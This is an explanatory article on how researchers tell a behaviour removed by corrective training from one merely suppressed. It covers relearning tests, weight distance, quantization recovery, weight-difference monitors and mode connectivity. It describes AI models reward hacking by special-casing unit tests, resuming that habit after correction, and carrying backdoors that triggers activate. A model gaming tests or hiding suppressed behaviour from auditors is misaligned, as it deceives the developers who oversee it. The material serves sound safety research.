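# Weight-space and representational tests for telling a removed behaviour from a blocked one

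## What is the difference between removing a behaviour and blocking its return?

Corrective training is further training that developers give a language model so that it stops doing something it learned earlier. They usually count the correction a success if the behaviour no longer appears in the model's outputs. But a model can pass that check and still contain most of what produced the behaviour, so that a little more training brings it back. Researchers have therefore proposed tests that examine the numbers that make up the model, the signals inside it while it runs, and how quickly the behaviour returns. Most of the evidence comes from machine unlearning, the study of how to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen some of its training data.

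Reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward in a way its developers did not intend, is a typical target of corrective training. For example, a coding model may earn reward when its program passes unit tests, which compare the program's outputs on fixed inputs with expected values. The program can pass by solving the problem, or by recognising the test inputs and returning the expected values, which programmers call special-casing. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* (2025) reports that the model occasionally did this in coding work. Suppose the developers of such a model repair the tests, train it further and find that it writes general solutions again.

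When a model stops special-casing tests after training, the behaviour may have been suppressed or removed. Suppression means that special-casing no longer appears in the outputs, but whatever produces it remains in the model. Removal means that whatever produced it is gone, so the model is no more disposed to special-case than one that never learned to. Obstruction makes the behaviour slow to relearn without removing what produces it. Suppression and obstruction can occur together, in which case the model doesn't special-case and is slow to relearn the habit, but still contains what produces it. A behaviour that has stopped can also return quickly. In an experiment in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026), a coding model that had stopped fooling its tests resumed within 22 training steps of meeting the flawed reward again, compared with the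 164 steps it took to learn the behaviour the first time.

Telling removal from blocking takes three models. The original checkpoint is the model before correction, when it still has the unwanted behaviour. The corrected model is the same model after training or editing meant to eliminate the behaviour. The clean reference is a comparable model that never learned the behaviour, for example one retrained without the relevant data. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), a study of reward hacking in coding, has something close to a clean reference. It trained some models in an environment with loopholes and trained control models in the same environment with the loopholes patched. Developers of large models rarely have such a reference because it means paying for the training twice.

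### A model with two weights

A language model computes its outputs with a large set of adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. It applies them in a series of layers, each of which takes in a list of numbers and passes a new list to the next. These intermediate numbers, called activations, change with every input, while the weights change only during training. Training uses a loss, a single number that is high when the outputs are far from the desired ones. The gradient gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Each training update moves the weights a small step in the direction opposite to the gradient.

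A toy model with two weights, a and b, shows why outputs reveal so little about a model's weights. The model takes in a number x and returns abx. The behaviour is present when ab = 6 and absent when ab = 0. Many pairs of weights meet each condition. The model returns 6x when (a, b) is (2, 3), (1, 6) or (12, 1/2). When a = 0, it returns zero for every x, whatever b is, so no test of outputs can tell (0, 3) from (0, 1) or (0, 0).

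Further training can distinguish models whose outputs are identical. Suppose a model with weights (a, b) outputs abx. The original checkpoint is (2, 3), and the correction sets a to zero, giving (0, 3). A clean reference at (0, 1) also outputs zero for every input. Both models are then trained towards the output 6 on the input x = 1, with the loss ½(ab − 6)². The gradient is (ab − 6)b for a and (ab − 6)a for b, so while a is zero, an update of step size η changes only a, and ab becomes 6ηb². At η = 0.01, the first update brings ab to 0.54 in the corrected model and 0.06 in the clean reference. The corrected model takes 16 updates to pass ab = 5, and the clean reference takes about 40. The corrected model relearns the behaviour faster because it keeps b = 3 from the original checkpoint, which doesn't affect its outputs while a is zero.

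At (0, 0) both gradients are zero, so plain gradient descent never moves the model. Its slowness comes from where training starts. Something similar holds for large models. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) found in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that rescaling the weights without changing any output can alter how fast a capability returns.

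### Reading a relearning time

Relearning time is the number of training updates needed to bring a behaviour back to a set level under a stated procedure. Golatkar and colleagues used it in 2020 to judge unlearning, reasoning that a model that recovers quickly cannot have lost much. Deeb and Roger (2024) point out in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* that the count has no baseline. If a set of facts returns after 50 updates, we can't tell from that number whether the model uncovered them or learned them afresh. They add that the measure fails against methods designed to make fine-tuning slow.

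*From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, 2025) uses a model retrained without the forgotten data as its baseline. It defines an unlearned model as resistant if it recovers no more than the retrained model under the same relearning procedure. The paper tested small image classifiers that had unlearned particular training images. After unlearning, accuracy on a set of atypical forgotten images was around 50 per cent. Fine-tuning on the remaining images alone raised it to nearly 100 per cent for many unlearning methods, while the retrained model stayed at 50 per cent. The extra accuracy can only have come from something the unlearned models still held.

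| Corrected model relearns | Usual reading | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| faster than the clean reference | a residue remains | the corrected model started closer to the set level |
| at the same speed | consistent with removal | a residue and an obstruction cancel |
| more slowly | obstruction or general damage | a residue may still be there |

In *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026), models that had only partly forgotten some facts began relearning at a higher level than their controls, so the experimenters had to adjust the measured advantage for this head start. The advantage remained after the adjustment.

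Slow relearning can also result from general damage to the model. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2026) sorts cases of forgetting by whether relearning restores the lost performance and whether unlearning also damaged performance on material the model should have kept. In one of its four classes, both kinds of performance collapse and relearning does not restore them. A model in that state returns to the old behaviour slowly because it is broken. Also timing how quickly the corrected model and the clean reference learn an unrelated task would help to reveal this, since an obstruction aimed at one behaviour should not slow other learning.

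Equal speed is the most misleading result. Suppose the clean reference needs 100 updates to acquire a behaviour. The corrected model has kept enough of the old mechanism that it would need only 40, but the correction also suppressed the unwanted output so strongly that the first 60 updates are spent reversing the suppression. Both models therefore take 100 updates, and their speed can't distinguish the corrected model from one that never learned the behaviour.

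Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) found both effects in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, on strings from an artificial grammar with four levels of rules, then fine-tuned them on strings that used only half of the rules until they stopped generating the other half. When training on the full grammar resumed, the networks relearned the deleted rules at the upper three levels faster than a freshly initialised network learned them, provided the restricted fine-tuning had not gone on too long. At the bottom level, they were slower than the fresh network from every starting point. A fresh network learns those rules within very few steps, while a fine-tuned one first has to undo the suppression. Relearning times grew with the length of the fine-tuning, and they began growing while the deleted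 rules were still readable in the activations, so loss of the rules cannot be the only cause. The fresh network is a rough baseline because it knows none of the grammar, whereas a proper clean reference would know the retained half. The timings also come from a single run.

### The split test

Deeb and Roger worked around the missing baseline by changing what they measured. They took facts that nobody could infer from one another and split them at random into two sets, T and V. They applied an unlearning method to both sets, retrained the model on T, and tested it on V. Retraining on T can't teach the model the facts in V, but it can undo a general tendency to withhold facts of that kind. Any facts in V that the model then recovers must still have been in its weights after unlearning.

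The main experiments used Llama 3 8B, Meta's open model, and three unlearning methods. One raised the loss on the facts to be forgotten while keeping it low on other text, one disturbed the activations that those facts produce, and one trained the model on wrong answers. The facts came from the dates of twentieth-century events, a general-knowledge examination and a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, with 628 questions in T and 157 in V. Unlearning used plain text, while retraining and testing used multiple-choice questions. The comparison covered only unlearned models that had lost at most 5 per cent of their accuracy on knowledge they were meant to keep. Deeb and Roger divided the unlearned model's accuracy on V after retraining by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. This recovery rate exceeded 88 per cent for facts from pretraining, the long first phase of training,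 which uses most of the model's training text. The rate would stay above zero even after complete removal, because guessing among four options gives 25 per cent accuracy. If the original model scored 60 per cent, for instance, a model that retained none of the facts would still have a rate of about 42 per cent, so the 88 per cent should be compared with a baseline of roughly that size.

Two checks support this interpretation. In the first, a model that had never seen a set of invented birthdays reached at most 31.2 per cent accuracy on V after retraining on T, so learning the birthdays in T helped little with those in V. In the second, Deeb and Roger deliberately created a case of suppression by teaching the birthdays to the first half of the layers, then confining the unlearning to the second half. Accuracy fell from 98 to 35 per cent, and retraining on T brought it back to 83 per cent.

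A high score on V is good evidence of a residue. A low score is much weaker evidence that there is none, as Deeb and Roger acknowledge, because a method might hide each fact in its own part of the model, and recovering T would then not help recover V. Their test did recover the facts from a model whose makers had tried to make it hard to fine-tune, but only after a wide search over training settings.

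The split became the standard way to look for a residue. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) adapts it to whole concepts by retraining on paragraphs about a concept that omit the answers to the test questions. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used it to compare methods on questions about cyber-security, where the original model scored 57.6 per cent. Negative preference optimisation (NPO), a common method that makes the forgotten text less probable than it was in the original model, lowered the score to 23.9, and retraining raised it back to 57.1. With the paper's own most resistant method, retraining raised the score only from 25.9 to 31.6. That low score is equally consistent with removal and with a strong block, because the comparison doesn't include a model that never knew the material.

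Kaleem (2026), in *Compared to What?*, built that missing model. He taught two small language models the birth cities of invented people and trained never-taught versions without 48 of those people. He also made suppressed versions by unlearning with the lower layers frozen, which kept the facts in those layers by construction. Output accuracy did not distinguish the suppressed models from the never-taught ones (0.51 to 0.58, where 0.5 means no separation and 1 means perfect separation). A version of the split test, scored by the gain on the held-out people, separated them at 0.65 to 0.80. When the larger model was unlearned with NPO, this test gave 0.58 to 0.61. That is weak evidence of a residue, because Kaleem ran the relearning on only one never-taught model and so could not measure chance variation. NPO also left a trace in the outputs, since the smaller model gave the correct city an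 average log-probability of −33 and −36 after NPO, compared with −9.0 for its never-taught version. Relearning presumably has to make up that deficit first, much as in the grammar experiment, so it may understate what remains.

### Forgetting a fact and losing a disposition

Most of the evidence comes from unlearning because it makes the three models comparatively easy to get. The experimenter starts with a forget set, the data whose influence should be removed, and a retain set, on which performance should stay the same. Retraining without the forget set produces the clean reference, at least for a small model. Questions about a fact have a right answer, so the experimenter can measure recovery by counting correct answers. Siddiqui and colleagues chose to unlearn individual images because, they argue, with knowledge or capabilities it is hard to pinpoint all the training examples responsible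 or to draw a clear line between what should go and what should stay.

Special-casing is a disposition, meaning a tendency to take one course when others are open. It draws on abilities that developers want to keep, such as reading a test file and writing a conditional statement. A clean reference, a model that never had the habit, has those abilities too and could special-case if a user asked. The habit has therefore been removed when a model is no more inclined to special-case than the clean reference and would pick up the habit no faster, even though it is still able to special-case.

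The split test does not work for special-casing, because training on some special-cased problems could teach even a clean model to special-case the rest. Birthdays avoid this problem, since learning some of them teaches a model nothing about the others. Deeb and Roger acknowledge the same limitation for coding ability, which they could not divide into independent parts. Testing a behaviour therefore requires giving the corrected model and the clean reference the same retraining and comparing the results.

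The 88 per cent recovery may not carry over to reward hacking either. On the invented birthdays, which the model had learned in a short later phase of training, recovery stayed high for the method that disturbs activations but fell below 35 per cent for the other two. Reward hacking also often arises late in training, so it may be easier to remove than pretrained knowledge, though one set of birthdays is weak evidence for this.

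Skills are a closer analogue to behaviours than facts are. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) compares models that had lost a skill with models that had never been trained in it. In models of SMILES, a notation that writes molecules as text, those never trained in the rule for closing rings needed 4 to 11 times as much training text to learn it as those that had lost it. For subject–verb agreement in English, the ratio ranged from 0.8 to 2.7, so in some comparisons the model that had lost the skill needed more text to learn it.

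## Does distance from the earlier weights show that a behaviour was removed?

Weight distance is the Euclidean (L2) distance between the original checkpoint and the corrected model, calculated as the square root of the sum of squared differences between matching weights. Developers already have both sets of weights, so measuring it needs no extra training and takes much less compute than timing how fast a behaviour returns. The hypothesis is that a model whose weights barely changed has kept most of what it had learned.

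Distance from the earlier weights can't show in general that a behaviour was removed, as the toy model that returns abx illustrates. Its original checkpoint is (2, 3). Moving to (20, 0.3) covers a distance of √(18² + 2.7²), or 18.2, but changes no output because the product is still 6. Moving to (2, 0) covers a distance of only 3 and reduces every output to zero. The weights of real networks can also change without changing the outputs. *WARP* (Maheri, Cadet and colleagues, 2025) used this to move image classifiers away from their original weights while preserving their predictions.

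When two models have both lost the behaviour, the one farther from the original checkpoint can also relearn it faster. The corrected model at (0, 3) lies 2 from the original checkpoint and takes 16 updates to pass ab = 5 again. A model at (0, 6) lies 3.6 away but takes only 4 updates under the same procedure, because a larger b makes the first steps larger. So the hypothesis can at best hold for the training methods that people actually use, and experiments are needed to test whether it does.

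### Distance and relearning in image classifiers

Siddiqui and colleagues tested it on classifiers small enough to retrain from scratch. Their main model was ResNet-18, a network of about 11 million weights, which they trained on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small images in ten classes. For the forget set, they chose 500 atypical pictures of airplanes, a tenth of that class. Even a model retrained without the typical airplanes would classify them correctly, so accuracy on those would not show whether they had been forgotten. They ran each unlearning method for 100 passes through the data. Then they fine-tuned the result for ten passes on the retained images, with 0, 10 or 100 of the forgotten ones mixed in, and measured accuracy on the rest of the forget set.

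The recovery to nearly 100 per cent described earlier, against about 50 per cent for the retrained model, came from fine-tuning with none of the forgotten images mixed in. Fine-tuning on new images of the same kind restored somewhat less accuracy, so part of the effect depends on images the network has seen before. Before fine-tuning, a standard privacy test that uses a model's loss to predict whether an image was in the training data had done about as well as guessing for nearly all of the methods.

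Distance from the original checkpoint distinguished the methods. Those that act on outputs or activations moved the weights least, and the images they had made the model forget came back.

| Method | What it does | Distance moved | Forget accuracy after fine-tuning on retained images only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random Relabeling | trains the forgotten images on random labels | small | nearly 100% |
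| SCRUB | drives outputs on the forgotten images away from the original model's | small | nearly 100% |
| Circuit Breakers | drives activations on those images away from the original model's | small | nearly 100% |
| Catastrophic Forgetting | fine-tunes on retained images while shrinking the weights | larger | 66% |
| Weight Distortion | adds noise to every weight, then fine-tunes on retained images | one of the two largest | 59% |
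| Weight Dist Reg | maximises the distance itself while keeping retained images correct | one of the two largest | well below 100% |

Siddiqui and colleagues designed the last two methods to exploit the hypothesis. Weight Distortion adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.02, which over 11 million weights moves the model a distance of about 66. After one pass of repair on the retained images, relearning raised forget accuracy to only 61 per cent, compared with 100 per cent after one pass of Catastrophic Forgetting. A third new method, which raises the loss halfway between the old and new models, moved the weights relatively little and resisted relearning less. Siddiqui and colleagues also examined models on the straight line between the old and new weights, and judged distance the more reliable predictor of resistance to relearning.

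The resistance came with lower accuracy. On CIFAR-10, test accuracy was 86.0 per cent after Weight Distortion, compared with 93.8 per cent for a network that had gone through one pass of Catastrophic Forgetting and still recognised every forgotten image. Later fine-tuning on retained images raised the Weight Distortion network's accuracy only to 89.6 per cent.

The two methods also did not produce a network that behaved like the clean reference. After the same fine-tuning on Imagenette, a set of larger photographs, the retrained model scored 64 per cent on the forget set, Weight Dist Reg 74, Weight Distortion 79 and SCRUB 93. By the paper's definition of resistance, the two networks that had moved far from the earlier weights still retained some of what they were meant to forget. Weight Dist Reg also lost its resistance on ResNet-34, which is about twice the size, although this may be because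 Siddiqui and colleagues reused the settings from the smaller network. They ran each experiment once.

Weight Distortion adds distance, but it also damages the whole network and repairs it with data that leave out the forgotten images, so the repair wouldn't rebuild anything that only those images needed. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) applies a similar idea to language models. Its method suppresses a skill by ordinary unlearning, mixes noise into the weights, and trains the damaged copy to imitate the suppressed model, whose outputs don't show the skill. Adding more noise made the skill harder to relearn, but the repair took proportionally more computation. A mixing setting of 0 keeps the suppressed model's weights, and higher settings move them towards a fresh random start. A setting of 0.2 helped when the target was a language ability, while arithmetic needed 0.55 or more.

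There is also a little evidence on behaviours. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) trained language models not to produce toxic text. Its method changed the weights much more than two standard preference methods did, especially from the middle layers onwards, and the resulting models resisted relearning better. This agrees with the hypothesis, but the method also acts directly on the activations of the final layers. Comparing three methods can't show whether the resistance came from the larger weight change or from this pressure on the activations.

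### Which weights moved

Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distance Is Not Enough* that distance measures how far the weights moved but not which weights moved. A large random change can damage everything equally, and a small change in the right place may be hard to undo. They propose the Forget-Retain Alignment Gap, which scores whether an update fell on weights that matter more for the forget set than for the retain set. The calculation needs no relearning run. It starts from a layer's input channels, which are the incoming activations, each weight multiplying one of them.

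1. Run the original checkpoint on 128 passages from the forget set and 128 from the retain set, and record how strongly each input channel activates on each.
2. Give every weight a forget importance, which is its absolute size times the ratio of forget activation to retain activation. Its retain importance uses the inverse ratio.
3. Square the change that unlearning made to each weight.
4. Compute the cosine similarity between the squared changes and the forget importances, over all the layers together. Do the same with the retain importances. For lists without negative numbers, this similarity is 1 when the lists are proportional and 0 when their non-zero entries never coincide.
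5. Subtract the retain similarity from the forget similarity.

Suppose a model has two weights of size 1. The first weight's channel activates at 4 on the forget set and 1 on the retain set, and the second's at 1 and 4. The forget importances are then (4, 0.25) and the retain importances (0.25, 4). An update that changes only the first weight by 1 has a similarity of 0.998 to the forget importances and 0.062 to the retain importances, a gap of 0.94. An update that changes both weights by 1 has a similarity of 0.75 to each, so the gap is zero, even though this update moves the weights farther (1.41 against 1).

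The score should predict relearning because the gradient for a weight has the activation of its input channel as a factor. Fine-tuning therefore hardly changes a weight whose channel is nearly inactive on the fine-tuning data. If unlearning edits weights whose channels are activated only by the forgotten text, later training on retained text hardly changes those edits. Chen and colleagues note that the argument weakens once the relearning data include the forgotten text, which activates those channels again.

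Chen and colleagues therefore tested the score under that harder condition. They used Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion weights and forget sets from TOFU, a benchmark of facts about invented authors. They measured recovery as the rise in extraction strength, which is 0 if the model cannot complete an answer and approaches 1 as it needs less of the answer as a prompt. Across 30 unlearned models, the rank correlation with recovery was −0.78 for the alignment gap and −0.36 for distance, where −1 would mean that a higher score always went with less recovery. Chen and colleagues had also designed one of the unlearning methods around the same principle, which could have biased the results in their score's favour. Without that method's models, the correlations were −0.74 and −0.10, and in the 3-billion-weight model greater distance was weakly associated with more recovery (+0.13).

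Their measurements for individual models suggest why distance did so badly. In the larger model, NPO moved the weights by 1.0, 2.0 and 2.6 as the forget set grew from 1 to 5 to 10 per cent of the data. Recovery also rose, from 0.07 to 0.19 to 0.34, so treating greater distance as a sign of more complete removal would have ranked these models in exactly the wrong order. The greater distance may not have caused the greater recovery, because a larger forget set also gives the relearning run more forgotten text to train on.

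The clean references, which were trained on the retain set alone, fit the hypothesis even less well. In the smaller model, they were only 2.8 to 3.3 from the original checkpoint, while two pruning methods, which set a small share of the weights to zero, produced models 111 to 122 away. So a model that never learned the facts can be close to one that did, at least when the facts were introduced in a short later phase of training, as they were here. The same may be true of reward hacking learned late in training, so removing it may not require a large change in the weights.

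Adding noise shows the opposite failure, in which the weights move far but the knowledge remains. Chen and colleagues added random noise to all the feed-forward weights of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, and tested it on questions about hazardous cyber-security knowledge. The noise moved the weights by 404, nearly as far as their own pruning method did (443), but accuracy fell only from 58.3 to 56.2 per cent. Fine-tuning on retained text then lowered accuracy slightly further. Judged by distance or by the lack of recovery, the noisy model would count as robustly unlearned. But the alignment gap, multiplied by 100, was only 0.39 for the noise, compared with 9.20 for the pruning. Noise helps only when it is strong enough to destroy something, as it presumably was in Weight Distortion.

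The gap is weaker for ordinary fine-tuning, where developers would most need it. Ordinary fine-tuning makes dense updates, which are small changes to nearly all the weights. On TOFU, every dense method scored between −0.002 and 0.016 on the same multiplied scale, while the two pruning methods scored from 0.2 to 5.8. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the score separates dense updates from selective ones far better than it ranks dense updates among themselves. Even the correlation of −0.74 may depend heavily on the pruning method that remained in the comparison. Special-casing poses a further problem because it uses the same coding abilities as honest solutions. The two kinds of program may activate much the same channels, in which case the forget and retain importances would hardly differ.

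A large gap doesn't establish removal either. In the smaller model, the pruning method that Chen and colleagues designed began with an extraction strength of 0.062, close to the 0.060 of the clean reference, which had never been trained on the facts. After ten passes of training on forgotten and retained text together, extraction strength was 0.75 for the pruned model and 0.37 for the clean reference. It was 0.82 for NPO and 0.999 for RMU, a method that disturbs the model's activations on the forgotten text. The pruned model relearned more slowly than the other unlearned models but still much faster than the clean reference. Its general performance was also lower than the clean reference's, at 0.41 compared with 0.59.

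### Recovery by rounding the weights

When unlearning moves a model's weights only slightly, quantization can bring the unlearned text back without any further training. Quantization rounds the weights to a small set of values so that the model takes less memory, and companies routinely use it to run large models on cheaper hardware. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested models made to forget BBC news articles and the Harry Potter novels by methods that lower the probability of the forgotten text while protecting performance on the rest. On average, the unlearned models kept 21 per cent of the targeted knowledge before quantization and 83 per cent after their weights were rounded to 4 bits, which allows 16 values.

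The novels are a clear example. The unlearning method raised the loss on the novels and penalised changes in the model's predictions on retained text. The table shows how closely each model's continuation of a passage matched the real text, and how well it answered questions about material it should have kept.

| Model | Match with the novels, full precision | Match after 4-bit rounding | Retained knowledge, full precision | Retained knowledge after 4-bit rounding |
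|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original checkpoint | 99.8 | 85.3 | 66.9 | 50.5 |
| Unlearned model | 13.0 | 75.6 | 33.7 | 51.3 |
| Retrained without the novels | 14.3 | 13.6 | 74.5 | 62.0 |

Rounding did not make the retrained model produce the text, so the text that reappeared must have been in the unlearned model's weights. Rounding also restored some of the knowledge that unlearning was meant to preserve but had damaged in the unlearned model. On both measures, the rounded unlearned model was close to the rounded original checkpoint.

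Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the width of the rounding steps. With N bits, the step is the largest absolute weight in a group divided by 2 to the power N − 1. If the largest weight is 200, the step is 25 at 4 bits, and every weight between −12.5 and 12.5 rounds to zero. If unlearning moves a weight from 3 to 7, rounding therefore erases the change. At 8 bits the step is only 1.56, so the two values round to 3.1 and 6.25 and the change survives. This fits the experiments, in which 8-bit rounding restored almost nothing. Unlearning usually runs at learning rates of 0.00001 or less, at most about a tenth of those common in ordinary training, so most weights stay within the interval that rounds to the same value.

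Total distance doesn't determine whether an update survives rounding, because the same distance can come from small changes to many weights or large changes to a few. Moving a million weights by 0.001 each gives a Euclidean distance of 1, and so does moving a hundred weights by 0.1 each. If the rounding step is 0.05, about 2 per cent of the million weights will change their rounded value, but all of the hundred will. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) measures the bin-change fraction, the share of edited weights whose rounded value differs before and after unlearning. Its method concentrates the changes in a few layers to raise that share. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) also attributes the problem to small changes spread across many weights, and proposes restricting each update to a few directions.

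*Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) offers a different explanation. It found that average retention on the news articles rose from about 13 to 54 per cent after 4-bit rounding. It argues that the forgetting holds only in a narrow region around the unlearned weights, so even the small shift caused by rounding undoes it. Random shifts of the same size would help to decide between the explanations. They should restore the text if the region is narrow in most directions, but not if recovery depends on weights returning to their old values. The close match with the rounded original checkpoint favours a return to old values, though both could be at work.

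Siddiqui and colleagues looked for the same effect in their image classifiers and didn't find it. Forget accuracy stayed level as they reduced the number of bits, until the whole network collapsed at around 8 bits. They suggest that language models are vulnerable because they have many more weights, so each needs to change only slightly during unlearning. The TOFU distances fit this explanation. On the largest forget set, NPO moved the smaller Llama model a distance of 1.07, or about 0.00003 per weight when spread over a little more than a billion weights.

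The classifiers also show that a negative result from rounding means little. Fine-tuning almost completely recovered the images SCRUB had made them forget, but rounding recovered none. Recovery by rounding is good evidence of suppression, particularly when the clean reference shows no recovery. If rounding recovers nothing, the update may have been larger than the rounding steps. Zhang and colleagues deliberately made updates this large by raising the learning rate and confining the changes to the parts of the model with the largest gradients on the forget set. In one configuration, the match with the novels then stayed at zero after rounding, but the model's score on a test of truthfulness fell from 35.1 to 0.2.

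### What the difference contains

The difference between two sets of weights contains much more information than its length alone. Maheri and colleagues point out that after light unlearning, the difference approximates the gradient on the forgotten examples, so someone with both models can partly reconstruct those examples. They moved the weights to defend against this. The leak is useful to an auditor because the difference can indicate what the training acted on.

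Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, developed a way to interpret the difference between a model's current and earlier weights. They take the difference in two matrices of each layer, the ones that write the results of attention and of the feed-forward block back into the model's running activations. They use singular value decomposition to split each difference into directions, ordered by how much they contribute, and keep the top 20 from each matrix. They then run ordinary conversations through the model, record the normal range of similarity between its activations and each direction, and flag any input that falls outside that range. The method needs no examples of the behaviour.

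In models with backdoors, where a secret trigger makes the model comply with harmful requests, the method flagged nearly all the triggered responses in most set-ups, with false alarms on under 1 per cent of ordinary conversations. Fine-tuning adds the backdoor behaviour, so this is some evidence that the method works for behaviours as well as facts. Results varied more across three models that had undergone unlearning. The method flagged 91 per cent of responses about Harry Potter in a model trained to forget the novels, and 95 per cent of responses to harmful requests in one trained with Circuit Breakers, but only 36 per cent in a model that had unlearned hazardous knowledge through RMU.

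Flagging shows where the training acted, which would be the same whether it suppressed the knowledge or removed it. Zhong and Raghunathan also altered the activations along the directions they had found. This restored much of the lost knowledge in the RMU model, which had been the hardest to monitor, and brought back harmful answers in the Circuit Breakers model. Those two cases are suppression, because an adjustment along a few directions can't supply detailed knowledge that the weights no longer hold. The method worked least well on the Harry Potter model. Zhong and Raghunathan think its training probably edited the knowledge more deeply, but suppression spread over more directions than they used would give the same result.

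## What does the straight path between old and new weights show?

Weight distance measures how far a model has moved, but not what lies between its old and new weights. To examine that, researchers mix the two sets of weights in varying proportions and test each mixture. If A and B are the parameter vectors of two models with the same architecture, the mixed model is

θ(t) = (1 − t)A + tB,

where t runs from 0 to 1. At t = 0.25, every weight is three quarters of its value in A plus a quarter of its value in B. The mixed models need no training, so the main cost is running each one on a test set.

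A barrier is a rise in loss along this path above the level expected from the endpoints. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, measured it as the highest error on the path minus the average error of the two endpoints. If both networks misclassify 8 per cent of images and the error peaks at 60 per cent halfway between them, the barrier is 52 percentage points. They called two networks linearly mode connected when the barrier was below 2 points.

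This formula misleads when the endpoints perform differently. Suppose the original checkpoint classifies all of the forget set correctly, the corrected model classifies half of it correctly, and accuracy falls steadily from one to the other. The lowest accuracy on the path is then 25 points below the endpoints' average, so the formula gives a barrier even though accuracy never drops below the corrected model's. Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) avoid this in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* by comparing each mixed model's loss with the matching weighted average of the endpoint losses. The problem hardly arises on the retain set, because both models should do well there.

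### From random data order to shared mechanisms

Frankle and colleagues tested whether the random order of training examples affects which solution a network reaches. They trained two copies of an image classifier from the same initial weights, on the same data in different orders. Each copy classified well, but except in the smallest network, error on the straight path between their weights rose to the level of random guessing. This rise disappeared if the copies shared the early part of training. The first 3 per cent was enough for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, and the first 20 per cent for ResNet-50 on the much larger ImageNet.

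Lubana and colleagues then asked whether networks that rely on different features of the input are connected. They added a small box to some of the CIFAR-10 training pictures, and its position indicated the class. The networks learned to use this shortcut, which resembles special-casing more closely than a memorised fact does. Lubana and colleagues fine-tuned these networks for 100 passes on pictures without boxes. At small and medium learning rates, the fine-tuned network usually stayed linearly connected to the original and still relied on the box when one was present. At a large learning rate, a barrier appeared and the network no longer relied on the box.

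Lubana and colleagues conjectured that two networks use different mechanisms if no straight low-loss path connects them, even after allowing for weight changes that leave the outputs the same. They cite work by Juneja and colleagues on language tasks, which also found that models without a linear connection generalised differently. They say explicitly that the converse may not hold, because networks with different mechanisms may still be connected.

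The conjecture is of limited use here because it relies on a definition of mechanisms based on outputs. Two networks share mechanisms if the same changes to the input, such as moving the box or swapping the picture, leave their performance unharmed. A network that has suppressed its response to the box can count as having the same mechanism as one that never learned to read it. A barrier between the corrected model and the original checkpoint would at most confirm that they respond differently to some inputs, which ordinary testing can also establish.

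Lubana and colleagues also built a training method on the idea, connectivity-based fine-tuning. It trains on clean examples while raising the loss near the middle of the path back to the original network, and it pulls together the average activations for pictures with and without the box. They tested it on CIFAR-100 networks that had seen boxes on 60 per cent of their training pictures, keeping the box but swapping the picture behind it. After ordinary fine-tuning at a small learning rate, the network gave the class indicated by the box 93.6 per cent of the time. Connectivity-based fine-tuning reduced this to 14.6 per cent, but when the term that creates the barrier was left out, the figure was 81.6 per cent. So moving the network away from the original solution helped to stop the behaviour, though these tests did not measure how easily it would return.

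### The path back to the original checkpoint

When Siddiqui and colleagues applied the test to their unlearned image classifiers, the absence of a barrier went with easy recovery. They found no barrier between the original network and the one unlearned with SCRUB, which regained almost all of its accuracy on the forgotten images after fine-tuning. They did find a barrier for the network unlearned with Catastrophic Forgetting, which had resisted relearning somewhat better, and for the one retrained without the forgotten images.

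The retrained network's barrier is weaker evidence than it looks. That network started from the same initial weights as the original, but the two were trained separately from the first step onward. The same was true of the copies in Frankle and colleagues' experiment, which had barriers between them even though they were trained on identical data. A network retrained on all the images, including the 500 left out here, would probably also have a barrier between it and the original. That control would show how much of the barrier comes from the missing images.

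Averaging itself can also create part of a barrier. *REPAIR* (2022) found that activations vary less in an averaged network than in either of the original networks, and that this loss grows with depth until units in the deeper layers hardly respond to the input. The paper proposes a method that restores the variation. Siddiqui and colleagues averaged the networks' stored activation statistics along with the weights, which probably doesn't correct for the lost variation.

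Siddiqui and colleagues' method of raising the loss halfway between the old and new models adapts connectivity-based fine-tuning and uses both retained and forgotten images. It produced a higher barrier than the other methods, but resisted relearning less than the two that moved the weights farthest. They suspect it falls short because it acts on the outputs and affects the weights only indirectly. A more general reason is that training can raise the loss at the midpoint without removing anything at the endpoint, so a barrier is weak evidence of removal if the developer trained for one. Applying the method as a second stage after SCRUB or Circuit Breakers still made the network substantially more resistant to relearning.

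### Barriers between models with identical outputs

Two models can compute the same function and still have a loss barrier on the straight path between them. In the toy model that returns abx, the weights (a, b) = (2, 3) and (20, 0.3) both give 6x, but their midpoint, (11, 1.65), gives 18.15x. With the loss ½(ab − 6)², both endpoints have a loss of zero and the midpoint has a loss of 73.8. In general, multiplying a by c and dividing b by c leaves the output at 6x, but the midpoint between the original and rescaled weights gives 1.5(2 + c + 1/c)x, which grows without limit as c increases.

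Zhao, Dehmamy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry*, proved a similar result for a broad class of networks, those in which scaling the input to the last activation function scales its output by a fixed power of the same factor. ReLU and its variants have this property. Two perfect solutions of such a network can have a barrier of any height between them, even after the best reordering of the neurons between the last two layers. If the size of the weights is bounded, so is the height of the barrier that this rescaling can create.

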